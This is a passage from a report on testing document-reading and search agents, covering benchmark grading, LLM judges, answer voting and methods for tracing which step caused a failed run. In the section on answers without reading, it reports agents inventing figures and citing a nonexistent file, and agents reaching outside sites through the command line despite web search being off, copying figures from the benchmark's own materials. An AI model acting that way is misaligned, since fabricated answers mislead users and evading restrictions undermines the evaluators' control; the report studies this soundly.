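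Rerunning the same agent doesn't help much either. In 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs, the agent gave the same wrong number three times. A user who reruns a question and gets the same figure could easily take that as confirmation.

Even 50 questions would be more than the 45 or so that Opus solved in an average run. But a vote over 30 attempts costs about $46 per question in model fees, compared with $1.56 for one attempt by Opus. On other material, a vote can also be less accurate than the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of its multiple-choice questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Choosing only strong models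 may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

A stricter voting rule can hold back some wrong answers. If the vote on the trust fund question had required two-thirds of the attempts to agree, it would have returned no answer. Checking the candidate figures against the table's totals is a better way to choose, because only one of them satisfies all three sums, however many agents gave the other. On 18 questions, at least one attempt was right but the most common answer was wrong. We don't know how many of these a check against the totals would correct, but the questions were chosen so that such a check is usually possible.

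### Grading by program

Tambi and colleagues had a short program grade the answers. It accepts the number on the reply's last answer line if it falls within a set range, usually a dollar either side of the correct amount, or a small fraction of a per cent for other figures. For every question they listed plausible wrong answers, such as the number from a neighbouring row or one with a misread digit, and made the range narrow enough to exclude them. The lists were poor predictions, as only 20 of the 303 listed wrong answers ever appeared, and 29 of the 38 wrong numbers that four or more agents gave weren't listed.

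They had also tried an LLM judge with the same answer key. It passed 32 wrong answers, most of them off by a single digit. If the judge graded every reply, this would have added about 1.5 points to the overall score. It must also have rejected most near misses, because well over 200 wrong numbers were only one digit off. So the judge wasn't bad in general, but most of the errors it missed were the kind the benchmark is meant to measure, and missing them makes OCR look more reliable than it is.

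LLM judges do better on shorter answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 judged whole-number exam answers and agreed with a fixed rule in 99.31 per cent of 70,431 runs. It was too lenient in 351. On open-ended questions, the main risk can be that judges are too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones among 624 answers, mostly because the reference answers were incomplete.

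An answer key can also help a judge by stating the accepted range. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) does this for numerical questions. For example, a key of 8,282 comes with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, which is 1 per cent either way and reasonable for a count of volunteers. On the trust fund question, 1 per cent would be about $67 million either way, and a judge using that range would accept every wrong number that the agents gave.

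### Answers without reading

Checking only the number in an answer doesn't show where it came from. Grok 4.7 gave a figure before reading any page in 36 of its 210 attempts, often right after a failed upload. Most of these figures were far off. In about half of Grok's failures, the figures in the reply didn't appear in anything it had read. One reply cited a file that doesn't exist, and another gave 1234.56 as the answer.

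The tools were partly at fault. According to Reducto's description of its upload tool, it accepts files from the agent's own disk, but the hosted service can't read that disk. The service rejected 411 such calls, 225 of them from Grok. That explains why so many uploads failed, but not why the agent then made up a number. The instructions allowed it to reply that the archive doesn't contain the answer, but didn't cover the case where it can't open the file.

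Four of Grok's 38 correct answers also used figures that appear in no tool output. These answers still count as solved. Grok may have remembered the figures from training.

Other agents took figures from outside sites. Web search was off, but the agents' command line could still reach the internet. Tambi and colleagues checked the 27 passing attempts that had visited outside sites and failed 13 of them because the agent had taken figures from a statute, the benchmark's own materials or another copy of a volume.

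### How far the scores apply

The questions are not typical of work with old accounts. A script looked for table cells whose values the surrounding totals confirm, so the answer key could be verified even where the parsed text was wrong. This favours faint and hard-to-read figures. Twenty of the 70 questions rely on very blurry scans, whereas only 77 of the 1,435 files have 80 pixels per inch or less. The misreading rate for the whole archive is probably much lower than these questions suggest. However, an agent can catch its errors on these questions by checking the totals, which it often can't do elsewhere.

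The questions are hard even with parsed text. Before the main test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 23 of the 70 draft questions (33 per cent) using the parsed text that Databricks supplies. It later solved 41.9 per cent of its attempts with the scans and Reducto. Tambi and colleagues reworded several questions between the two runs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Language-model agents wrote the questions and the programs that calculate the answers. Other agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, checked the answer key by rereading the scans. Opus then ranked first on the benchmark, and any answer in the key that matched one of its misreadings would have helped it. This is unlikely, because the table's totals had to confirm each answer. The authors reviewed every question, but no specialist in government accounts did, and no people took the test for comparison.

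Tambi and her colleagues work at Veris AI, which makes the simulated Dropbox, and released the benchmark with Reducto. Veris has an interest in showing that agents need testing in simulated workplaces. Reducto's position is more awkward because its reader probably introduced many of the misread digits, and the study did not compare it with another reader.

Such a comparison could change the scores considerably. Reducto's *Introducing BenchBench* tested eight document readers, including the company's own, and found that tilting the pages by 2 to 4 degrees changed the overall rank of seven of them. The tilt also changed which reader came first on 6 of 12 benchmarks, although the typical score fell by only 2.2 per cent. A scan at 60 pixels per inch could well affect some readers more than others too, so an agent that looks weak with one reader might do much better with another.

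## Finding the step that caused a wrong answer

TreasuryQA Bench assigned each failed attempt one main cause, but a run often goes wrong at several points, each leading to the next. A score on the final answer can't distinguish these errors and may miss the failure entirely. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a test built from telemetry logs, grades an agent's records as well as its answer. In 123 of 216 failed runs, the answer passed its check. Checks on the answer alone found every recorded fault in only 14 of the 216.

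### One trace, four labels

Take again the question of whether revenue at Halden, the invented toolmaker, grew faster in 2023 than in 2022 (it did, by 15 per cent against 10). An agent that relies on a forecast for 2023 might leave this trace:

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Searches for Halden's 2022 income statement and opens it | Revenue rose by 10% |
| 2 | Searches for "Halden expected growth 2023" | The outlook page of the 2022 report, which forecasts 5% |
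| 3 | Decides that it has a figure for each year and stops searching | The 2023 report stays unopened |
| 4 | Answers "No, growth slowed to 5 per cent" and cites both pages | Wrong |

Four labels fit this run. The agent wrote a poor query, asking for a forecast instead of a result. It therefore missed a page it needed, stopped too early, and presented a guess as the actual growth. A study that allows only one label per run needs a rule for choosing among them.

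Under MADQA's citation rule, this would count as a comprehension failure because one of the two cited pages, the 2022 income statement, is in the evidence set. But the agent read both pages correctly. If it had cited only the outlook page, the same run would count as a navigation failure.

An LLM judge that reads the whole trace can detect the unopened report, but it still has to choose between steps 2, 3 and 4, and judges often disagree. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each judged which step caused the failure in 1,496 traces. All three agreed on 766 traces and two of the three agreed on 346. People had to settle the other 384.

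People also disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had caused each failure. Of the steps marked by at least one annotator, 16.2 per cent were marked by all three and 56.1 per cent by only one.

A judge can also match the labels without understanding the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always picks the last step was correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the test sets they examined. Many failures are omissions, in which the agent stops while it could still succeed. Of 596 failures by customer-service agents, only 66 had a step that made the right outcome impossible. For the rest, the "decisive step" was, by convention, the point where the agent stopped trying.

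The Halden run has no decisive step in this sense either. The agent only reads, so none of its steps prevented it from opening the 2023 report later. A search-and-read agent can still open a document it missed until its budget runs out.

### Replacing a step and rerunning

To test a diagnosis, researchers can restore a run to the point just before the suspect step, substitute a better step, and let the same agent continue. They also need to restart the run without the correction, because the agent might succeed on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the difference causal repair. If *a* is the original action at step *t*, *a*′ is its replacement, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 when the *j*th of *k* continuations succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

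causal repair = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*), summed over *j* = 1 to *k*

For the Halden run, ten continuations of each kind might give these invented results, if an answer counts as correct only when it includes both growth rates:

| Step | Replacement | Correct with replacement | Correct with original | Causal repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Search for the 2023 income statement | 9 | 3 | +60 points |
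| 3 | Make another search, for the 2023 report | 8 | 0 | +80 points |
| 4 | Reply that the 2023 figure is missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting either the query or the stop is enough to make the answer correct. A rule that selects the earliest fault would pick the query, while one that selects the fault with the largest effect would pick the stop. The guess doesn't count as a cause under this method, which counts only correct answers. An honest reply that the figure was missing would have served the user better, but it wouldn't have made the answer correct.

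Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose 62 failed runs in a simulated back office, and tested each correction by continuing the run five times. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its email to the customer was incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of the five continuations, compared with one when it sent the original email. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three continuations, compared with none without that change. The run could therefore be repaired at either step.

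Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent never succeeded. With the original amount, the agent succeeded in three of five runs. If the change had been harmless, a test that left out the runs with the original amount could have credited Gemini with a repair that the agent would have made by itself.

Failed runs often succeed when restarted without any change. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that seldom corrected themselves when restarted from the agent's first irreversible action. Even so, restarting these runs at a random step, with the original action, succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. *MASIF* (2026) also compared repairs with unchanged restarts, in seven set-ups with several cooperating agents. In four of them, repairs corrected substantially more failures than unchanged restarts did. In another, unchanged restarts corrected 42.1 per cent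 of failures, and repairs had no clear further benefit.

The rule for counting a success matters too. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. Suppose that five replacements all do nothing, and that each rerun has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding anyway. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

so two times out of three the method would blame a harmless step. *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds, which happens by luck only 0.2² = 4 per cent of the time if a single replacement gets two tries. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids relying on single successes by measuring how far a change at one step shifts the whole distribution of outcomes.

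All these methods assume that the restart recreates the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed program in place of the model. They restored 24 saved states, and the continuations differed from the original run in 9 cases when simulated tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined the tool failures. The restored copies all matched one another, so only a comparison with the original run could reveal the fault. The fault didn't change any final grade in this test, but a search agent could have a similar problem if the search index or a web page had changed since the first run.

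### How Doctor-RAG diagnoses and repairs a run

Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, use a diagnosis to decide how much of a failed run to keep. Their system, published in April 2026, first asks a model whether the retrieved documents are sufficient to answer the question. If they are, the fault must lie in the reasoning or in the form of the answer. If they aren't, the search tool may have failed on a good query, or bad reasoning may have produced a bad query. (The form of the answer can be at fault here too.)

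The model then picks one type of error and finds the earliest faulty step. The system keeps everything before that step and repairs the rest according to the type:

| Diagnosis | Repair |
| --- | --- |
| Format error | Rewrite only the final answer |
| Reasoning error | Reason again from the last sound step, using all the documents already found |
| Retriever error (good query, poor results) | Reword the earlier queries and retrieve more documents |
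| Search error (bad query) | Write a new plan, then search and reason again from that step |

In the Halden run, a good check would detect that the 2023 income statement is missing. The system would then diagnose a search error at step 2, keep the 10 per cent from step 1, and search again. But if the check accepted the forecast as the 2023 figure, the system would diagnose a reasoning error and make the agent redo its reasoning from two pages that don't contain the answer.

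The earliest fault is a sensible place to restart, since going back a little too far mostly uses extra tokens. It is less useful for assigning blame. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wastes part of its budget and later makes a separate mistake. The earlier waste is to blame only if the lost budget plausibly kept the agent from avoiding the mistake.

Jiao and colleagues tested Doctor-RAG on failed runs from three agent designs (ReAct, Search-o1 and Search-R1), each running on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and the document collection was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They compared Doctor-RAG with three other ways of repairing the same failures. The first was to rerun the agent from scratch. The second, step-wise retry, checks the reasoning step by step and continues from the part it accepts, without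 classifying the error. The third, RAG-Critic, classifies the error only broadly and plans a recovery, but doesn't locate the faulty step.

The table gives the results for ReAct with Qwen3-8B. The three middle columns show the gain in exact-match accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Failures repaired | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Tokens per repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
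| Rerun | 15.7% | 17.4 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 8,113 |
| Step-wise retry | 11.5% | 12.4 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 9,927 |
| RAG-Critic | 17.9% | 18.0 | 13.4 | 8.6 | 15,610 |
| Doctor-RAG | 26.1% | 25.8 | 19.6 | 10.0 | 5,261 |

Doctor-RAG repaired more failures than a rerun in all nine pairings of agent and model, and used 19 to 51 per cent fewer tokens. In the pairing above, the reduction is 35 per cent. Jiao and colleagues report 26.8 per cent, but that figure matches their results for Search-o1. Their separate efficiency comparison lists higher token counts for reruns, which would make the reduction 46 per cent.

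The accuracy gains overstate what a user could expect. The researchers selected the failed runs by comparing their answers with the reference answers, which a user doesn't have. A system that also tried to repair correct answers would spoil some of them. The test also requires an exact match, so it counts a correct answer in different words as a failure, and some repairs only changed the wording.

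### Does a successful repair prove the diagnosis?

A rerun without any diagnosis repaired 15.7 per cent of the failures in that table, while Doctor-RAG repaired 26.1 per cent. As many as three in five of Doctor-RAG's repairs may therefore be on questions that a rerun would also have fixed. Jiao and colleagues don't report how many failures both methods repaired.

In Doctor-RAG's main example, the question was whether Pulandian District or Kaiyuan is further south in China. The agent had found documents that put Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the northeast, but it answered Kaiyuan. Doctor-RAG kept the documents, redid the reasoning and got Pulandian. The diagnosis of a reasoning error is convincing because the documents contradict the first answer. The corrected answer adds little support for it, since a guess between two places would be right half the time.

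Doctor-RAG can also succeed with the wrong diagnosis. Its diagnoses matched human labels only about 61 per cent of the time, but replacing them with correct ones raised accuracy by at most 2.2 points in any pairing of agent and question set, and lowered it by 0.2 points in one. Jiao and colleagues expect future gains to come more from better diagnosis than from better repairs, but these results suggest that better diagnosis would add little.

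This is likely because the repairs overlap. When the model fixes a format error, for instance, it gets the question and the retrieved documents again, so it can correct a reasoning error at the same time. Removing the error types lowered the average gain on HotpotQA from 17.3 to 13.9 points, so knowing the type of error helps, but most repairs don't seem to depend on it.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for targeted repair. The study examined 536 failures by multi-agent systems on web tasks. Restarting the whole task, with or without feedback, succeeded within three attempts in at most 6.9 per cent of cases. A single correction at a suspicious step succeeded in 20.15 per cent, so luck is unlikely to explain most of those repairs. But the correction also told the agent what seemed to be wrong, and a useful hint can make a run succeed without identifying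 the original cause.

A failed rerun doesn't confirm a diagnosis either. In the same study, reruns reproduced the original failure only 68 per cent of the time, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Many of the other reruns failed in a different way.

### Where the labels come from

Doctor-RAG's error types correspond to the repairs it can make. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, instead based their error types on the parts of a fixed pipeline, which splits documents into passages, retrieves some, reranks them and writes an answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed debates in which several models discussed a question over more than one round. They chose six broad categories, and language models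 proposed finer labels from the traces and grouped them, with some human editing.

| | Jiao and colleagues | Leung and colleagues | Pitre and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels per failure | One type, and a step where it applies | The earliest faulty stage, with one or more types within it | As many as apply |
| Program against people | About 61% accuracy | 57.8% agreement on stage, 40.3% on type | F1 of 0.91 on broad labels, 0.84 on fine ones |
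| People against each other | Not reported | Not reported | Overlap of 0.82 on broad labels, 0.73 on fine ones |

The overlap in the last row is the Jaccard index, the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number that either of them used. Pitre and colleagues' labels look the most reliable on this measure, but it doesn't correct for chance agreement. Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates and faulty group decisions in 83.4 per cent, so annotators who applied both labels every time would agree quite often without reading the debates.

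Leung and colleagues' program classifies some errors differently from people, partly because it counts a wrong answer as a writing error whenever the model that wrote it received more than half of the passages needed. If an answer needs three passages and the model receives two, the program would count a writing error, even though the missing passage may be the reason the answer is wrong. Of the 161 errors that people traced to retrieval, the program classified 40 as writing errors.

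Still, the labels helped identify useful changes. Leung and colleagues split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, and errors fell from 832 to 534. According to the program's own labels, errors from splitting, retrieval and reranking fell sharply, while errors in writing the answer stayed about the same. We would expect this pattern if the labels were correct, although passing more passages to the model often helps anyway.

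When only failed runs are labelled, an error that is common in all runs can also be mistaken for a cause of failure. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent. The models doing the labelling marked a failure to recover from mistakes in 37 per cent of successful debates and 94 per cent of failed ones, but they were given different prompts for the two groups, and for failed debates they were told that the debate had failed. The label also partly restates the outcome, since a debate that ends with the right answer has usually recovered from its mistakes.

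An experiment in the same study avoids both problems. When the agents were given retrieved evidence for the same HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions, their failure rate fell from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. The drop shows that missing evidence caused many of the failures, but it doesn't explain any single one.

### What a failure report should contain

A report on the Halden run could look like this, with invented figures where the trace has none:

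| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence set | Income statements in the 2022 and 2023 reports |
| Pages read | 2022 income statement, 2022 outlook page |
| Pages cited | The same two |
| Repeated runs | Wrong in 8 of 10 fresh attempts |
| Budget | 2 of 15 searches used |
| Check on the grader | A person confirmed that the answer is wrong |
| Labels | Poor query (step 2), early stop (step 3), guess (step 4) |

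Comparing the evidence set with the list of pages read shows that the agent never saw the 2023 income statement, a failure the citation rule did not detect. The list should separate pages the agent opened from those it saw only as snippets. The evidence set should also include any alternative pages that supply the same evidence, or skipping an unnecessary page will count as the cause of a wrong answer.

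The remaining search budget shows whether an agent stopped on its own or the harness forced it to answer. The Halden agent stopped on its own with 13 searches left, so a larger budget wouldn't have helped. Repeated runs show whether the fault occurs often enough to be worth fixing. Showing that one step caused the failure also requires reruns with and without a correction at that step, and evidence that the restart matches the original run.

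The grader can miss errors and can also mark answers wrong when they aren't. In TreasuryQA Bench, an LLM judge passed answers that were a digit off. Leung and colleagues checked 406 answers that their grader had marked wrong and found that 29 were not errors. Without that check, they would have assigned a cause of failure to those 29 answers too.
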